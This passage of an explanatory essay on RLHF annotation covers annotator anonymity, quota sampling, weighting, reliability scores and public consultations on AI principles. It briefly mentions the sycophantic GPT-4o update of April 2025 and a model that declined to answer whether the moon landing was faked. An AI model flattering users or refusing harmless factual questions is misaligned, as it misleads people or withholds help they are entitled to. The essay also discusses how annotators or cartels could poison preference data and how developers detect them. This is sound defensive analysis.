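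That is one anonymous person's account, and there is no sign that it changed a model. There is no well-documented public case of annotators secretly changing a widely used chatbot through preference data. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that user ratings can affect a deployed model, but OpenAI did not report that anyone had manipulated them. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because developers publish too little for outsiders to look for attacks, and a company that found one might not announce it.

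Anonymity makes detection harder. If a dataset doesn't show which choices came from the same person, nobody can notice that one annotator always favours a particular company, or that 40 accounts give the same unusual answers. Dismissed workers can also return if the platform has no way to recognise them.

Anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong. The contractors who described their work to Cox did so without permission to speak to the press. Annotators may have to judge responses about religion, sexuality or their own government, and publishing their judgments could endanger some of them. Removing names does not always prevent identification, since a small project may have only one Malay-speaking biologist, whom others could recognize from that description.

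Identity checks also carry risks. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law, according to a summary written by ChatGPT (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). The group alleges that Outlier tracks workers unlawfully, uses invasive biometric checks and has failed to give people access to their data. Regulators have yet to decide whether the allegations are justified.

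Developers can look for suspicious patterns without knowing workers' names. If the platform keeps the identity records and gives each person a code that stays the same, the developer can see which choices came from the same person, limit how many of the labels one person supplies, and remove that person's labels if they prove false. The codes are reliable only if the platform's identity check catches duplicate accounts, since someone with five accounts will have five codes.

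## Ways to widen the crowd or correct for it

Developers can recruit a wider range of annotators or adjust the data they get from a narrow range. Whether either is worth the money depends on what the annotators are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to more cases, give independent evidence, or hold authority. If they hold authority, designers have a reason to accept their decisions because of whom they represent, even if the designers would have decided differently.

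### When a sample has to be representative

There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne argues that a company is entitled to choose for its own product. It should then hire people who can apply its choice consistently. A cross-section of the public would add little, except perhaps information about what customers like.

The company needs people who know about medicines to check whether a chatbot has given the right dose, because that is a question of fact. Judging whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song requires evidence of what a community thinks, which usually comes from asking a sample that resembles the community.

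Coyne's example of authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. On this view, the annotators should be a randomly chosen, representative group acting as a "mini-legislature". The example is debatable because the election had a winner, so someone could reasonably treat the question like the one about the dose. People can therefore disagree about which role a task calls for before they disagree about the answer.

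The role also determines which quality checks make sense. Removing annotators who often disagree with the company's researchers is reasonable when the task is to apply a house style, but it biases a sample meant to represent the public. Many preference comparisons involve tone, facts and politics at once. Coyne recommends separating these questions and giving each to suitable annotators, but this costs more, and someone must still decide how much each answer counts.

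Representativeness is also different from diversity. A developer who wants to know how a response could hurt people needs to hear from each group it might hurt. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 100 people will include about one member, so the developer would have to recruit more members than the group's share of the population.

### Quota samples

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used quotas to match the samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they set up 33 studies, one per country, so that countries with many Prolific members would not crowd out the others.

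PRISM's participants chose their own topics and scored the responses of 21 language models on a slider. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £15,750 in total. That is much less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a small vendor order, but PRISM is also a much smaller dataset.

The samples did not fully match the census even on the three chosen traits, and Kirk and colleagues could only partly correct the difference. Across the whole group, participants were born in 75 countries, but they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

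To test how much the choice of sample matters, Kirk and colleagues also repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the whole population rated poorly. In the American sample, all-male groups chose less well for the population than mixed groups of the same size.

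Groups of 100 White Americans, on the other hand, seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White groups.

Better sampling also cannot make people agree. When American participants chose among responses from four models, they picked the best-liked model's response at most 45% of the time. Any single model would have left a majority without the response they preferred, so pooling different preferences causes losses even when the sample is good.

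Quotas don't correct the self-selection bias described earlier when it comes from traits that nobody measured. Everyone in PRISM, for example, had joined Prolific and was willing to spend over an hour talking to chatbots. Quotas also don't fix inconsistent answers, such as the very different scores that some PRISM participants gave to the same reply.

### More countries and more varied responses

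Meta has paid for a much larger collection. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired the participants at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The full group is not balanced, but a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

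The work was spread more evenly than in the early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. Half of the annotators made at least that many, which accounts for at least 52% of the total, so a handful of people can't have made more than about half. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, which lets researchers see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

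Recruiting varied people helps only if the responses they compare also vary. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the religious annotators have to pick one anyway, and the data will not show this difference between the two groups.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a separate YouGov survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants saw everyday requests with four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their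 range covered only 41% of people's scores.

That figure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each participant answered 20 of the 60 prompts, and about seven of those would have concerned either one of the two main value dimensions. If someone picked at random among the three prepared responses, their score would vary by about 0.15 around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the spread among people is therefore chance, which affected the models' scores less because they were averaged over many more answers. Chance does not explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

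Developers usually generate each response independently. As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of response sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on the more varied sets learned to favour whichever values the researchers had selected, and beat their original versions on those values about 70% to 90% of the time. Models trained on ordinary response sets did hardly better than chance.

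A language model both chose the preferred responses in that training experiment and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that varied responses make a preference easier to learn, but not whether people liked the trained models better. Varied responses may also have a drawback, since most are meant to differ from what the current model tends to write.

### Weighting the answers

Weighting corrects a sample after it is collected by counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 annotators whether they prefer response A, and 900 of them are under 45, compared with half of the population. If 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer A, the sample gives 58%, but the true figure is 50%.

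To correct this, the developer gives each group half of the total weight. Each older annotator then counts nine times as much as a younger one. The estimate becomes 50%, but it depends heavily on only 100 people. The formula for the effective number of annotators gives the loss of precision, with each person's share of the weight in place of their share of the work:

N_eff = 1 / (900 × (0.5 / 900)² + 100 × (0.5 / 100)²) = 360

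The developer has paid 1,000 people but gets only the precision of a sample of 360. Developers commonly compromise by capping the weights, which leaves some of the bias but keeps more of the precision.

| Weight of an older annotator compared with a younger one | Estimated preference for A | Effective number of annotators | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 3 | 55% | 800 | ±3.4 points |
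| 9 | 50% | 360 | ±5.2 points |

In RLHF, a developer can apply the weights by scaling how much each comparison adjusts the reward model. The developer can also reduce the influence of very prolific annotators by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made.

Weighting relies on the older annotators resembling older people in general. Suppose that older people who join an online platform are unusual, and 55% of them prefer A. The unweighted figure is then 59.5% and the fully weighted figure 57.5%, but the true figure is still 50%. Weighting removes only a fifth of the bias and shrinks the effective sample by nearly two thirds. It also magnifies the effect of fraud, because a young person who claims to be 60 gets nine times the influence.

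### Keeping annotators separate

A developer can train a model to predict what each annotator would choose, instead of merging everyone's choices into one score. Coyne describes a version called jury learning, in which the developer decides which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. The developer can change the mix later without collecting new data, but has to keep a code identifying each annotator, collect enough judgements from each for the model to learn a pattern, and justify the make-up of the jury.

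Training a separate model for each demographic group needs less data per person. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany who rated responses to prompts about gender. A model trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than one trained on men's. On emotional awareness, a model trained on liberals' ratings did about five points better than one trained on conservatives', and a model trained on White participants' ratings did about five points better than one trained on Black participants'.

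Members of the same group still disagreed a great deal. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A "women's model" therefore pools many conflicting opinions, much as a model for everyone does. This fits the earlier finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that knowing the individual improves predictions far more than knowing their demographic traits.

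Ali and colleagues got a larger effect from how they handled disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating of each response. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since taking the majority reduces 5,475 toxicity ratings to at most 1,761, one per response. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

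### Estimating who is reliable

If a developer records which annotator made each choice, it can also estimate how reliable each person is, even without knowing the right answers. When several people judge the same pairs and make independent mistakes, the accurate ones will often agree with each other, while someone who clicks at random will agree with others only about as often as chance predicts. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a method that uses this pattern to weight each person's vote.

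Giving more weight to the more accurate annotators can make a group substantially more accurate. Suppose two annotators are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 88% of the time. If the two accurate annotators decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, the group is right 93% of the time. Chhan and colleagues found that a weighted vote usually beat a majority vote in simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who compared the movements of simulated robots, especially when the members differed widely in accuracy. They did not test the method with real annotators or on language.

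Earlier mathematical work that Chhan and colleagues cite proved that the method also withstands a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result, and can identify its members. But the method depends on most of the crowd sharing one goal. People who sincerely want something different from the majority produce the same pattern as a cartel, and Chhan and colleagues use the word for any minority that consistently disagrees. A developer can use the calculation to detect such a group, but someone then has to find out whether its members are saboteurs. If they are not, the developer may want to train a separate model for them instead of reducing their weight. The method also needs several judgements of every pair, which multiplies the cost of a project that normally buys one judgement per pair.

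### Limiting exaggeration

Reliability weights offer little protection against an annotator who is otherwise careful but exaggerates. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each annotator and use the median of the models' scores. This limits the effect of exaggeration, as in the earlier example about how formal a chatbot should be.

But the median gives the same result if that annotator is not exaggerating and the winning response would seriously harm them. A rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores strong preferences that are sincere, which is one reason for the loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved unavoidable in the worst case.

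Another approach is to require support from different camps. Anthropic's public consultation in 2023 used a rule called group-aware consensus. Software sorts participants into groups by how they vote, then scores each proposal by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 30% of the other support a proposal, it has 82% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' support gives it a score of only 0.29. A proposal with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The larger group therefore cannot win by voting as a bloc, but objectors who vote together can block almost any proposal if there are enough of them for the software to treat as a group.

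### Leaderboards for different groups

A single leaderboard ranking can hide differences between groups of voters. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models in PRISM separately by region, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, and one model did well on controversial topics but poorly on everyday ones.

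Publishing such rankings would take little extra work once voters had given their details, and would show buyers in Lagos or Jakarta that the overall winner may not suit their users. But small groups produce unstable rankings. Kirk and colleagues found that with samples of 100 people, chance alone could put any of about ten models near the top. If 1,000 people each vote once, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but for a group of 50 of those people the margin is about 14 points. Public sites would also have to ask visitors for personal details that many may not want to give, and could not easily check the answers.

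### Whose judgement AI feedback copies

AI feedback avoids tired annotators and rushed piecework, but it still reflects human judgement. Coyne describes it as a mixture of the designers' views, extended through the written principles, and other people's views, which the judging model draws from a huge body of text when it interprets those principles.

The judging model may also have learned from earlier annotators. OpenAI acknowledged this about a model it built to rank responses according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The company instructed the model only to apply the Spec's rules, but had previously trained it on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted them. If those annotators were few or unrepresentative, AI feedback can pass on their preferences.

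Precise principles reduce the influence of the judging model's own leanings. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely expressed traditional values by default. Yet when the researchers told GPT-4o which value to look for, it picked the matching response 80% to 91% of the time. A judging model can therefore apply a value it would not express unprompted, as long as the principle specifies that value. If the model is told only to pick the "better" response, its own leanings will matter more. Two companies have asked the public to help word the principles.

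### Public consultation on written principles

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on a consultation in 2023. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a written constitution and trained a model on it. OpenAI held a consultation in 2025 and described it in *Collective alignment* (2025).

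| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US |
| Selection | Matched on age, gender, income and region, but not race | Varied backgrounds; had to read English |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain why |
| Who decided what to use | Researchers, with a consensus formula | Researchers and internal reviewers |
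| Result | An experimental model | Changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or outside what a constitution could affect, which left 275. They ranked these by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

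Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

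People can want a chatbot to answer differently from how they would answer themselves. The public constitution moved the model's answers to opinion-survey questions 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

This comparison is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most studies of annotators' influence, because the researchers changed only one thing. But the consultation covered only part of the training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback data, so earlier annotators' preferences shaped them equally. The sample also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because they had produced poor data in a trial run. Chatbots may still affect these people, who may have different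 worries about them.

OpenAI's participants never saw the Model Spec. The company compared their rankings with those of a model it had built to apply the Spec, and the two sets agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidelines on political content.

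The ranking model had learned from human preferences and might have matched participants for that reason, so the 80% is not a clean measure of public support for the Spec. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It judged each proposal against its safety policy and practical limits, and was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

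In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which includes about 15,000 criteria, many of them written by participants, for judging responses to 986 prompts. Unlike a click, a written criterion gives outsiders a reason they can examine and dispute. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria matched an individual's preference between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

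The criteria often conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another wanted it to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, it includes a mention of gender equality but not either participant's request. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects participants' dominant views, so a developer who trained on it would again lose much of the disagreement the project recorded.

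### Paying for diversity and sharing decisions

All these remedies can change whose preferences a developer records without changing who decides how to use them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers and clients often choose which values annotators should prioritise. For example, a company could hire annotators from 50 countries but give them all the same instructions written in California.

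Kirk and colleagues similarly criticize their own field, calling participation "thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work usually don't share in the profits. They also argue that participation is effective only if developers act on what people tell them. Good pay addresses part of this criticism. Community Alignment's annotators earned far more than most crowdworkers, but higher pay doesn't give annotators a say in which model Meta releases.

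A company can reasonably argue that it should keep the final decision, because it has to answer for any harm and knows about risks that participants cannot see from a few prompts, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. Coyne accepts that keeping responsibility with developers has advantages. The problem is presenting a decision as the public's while the company keeps control of it, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

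For Coyne, annotators have authority only if they are representative and the developer has agreed to let them decide. Anthropic's consultation came closer to this than OpenAI's, since participants supplied most of the rules and a formula did much of the selection. Coyne thinks it probably gave participants some authority. But the researchers chose the formula, the cut-off and which statements to remove. OpenAI's participants gave evidence about their preferences, which the company weighed against other considerations. To give participants authority over a question, a company would have to say before the vote which results it would be bound to accept.
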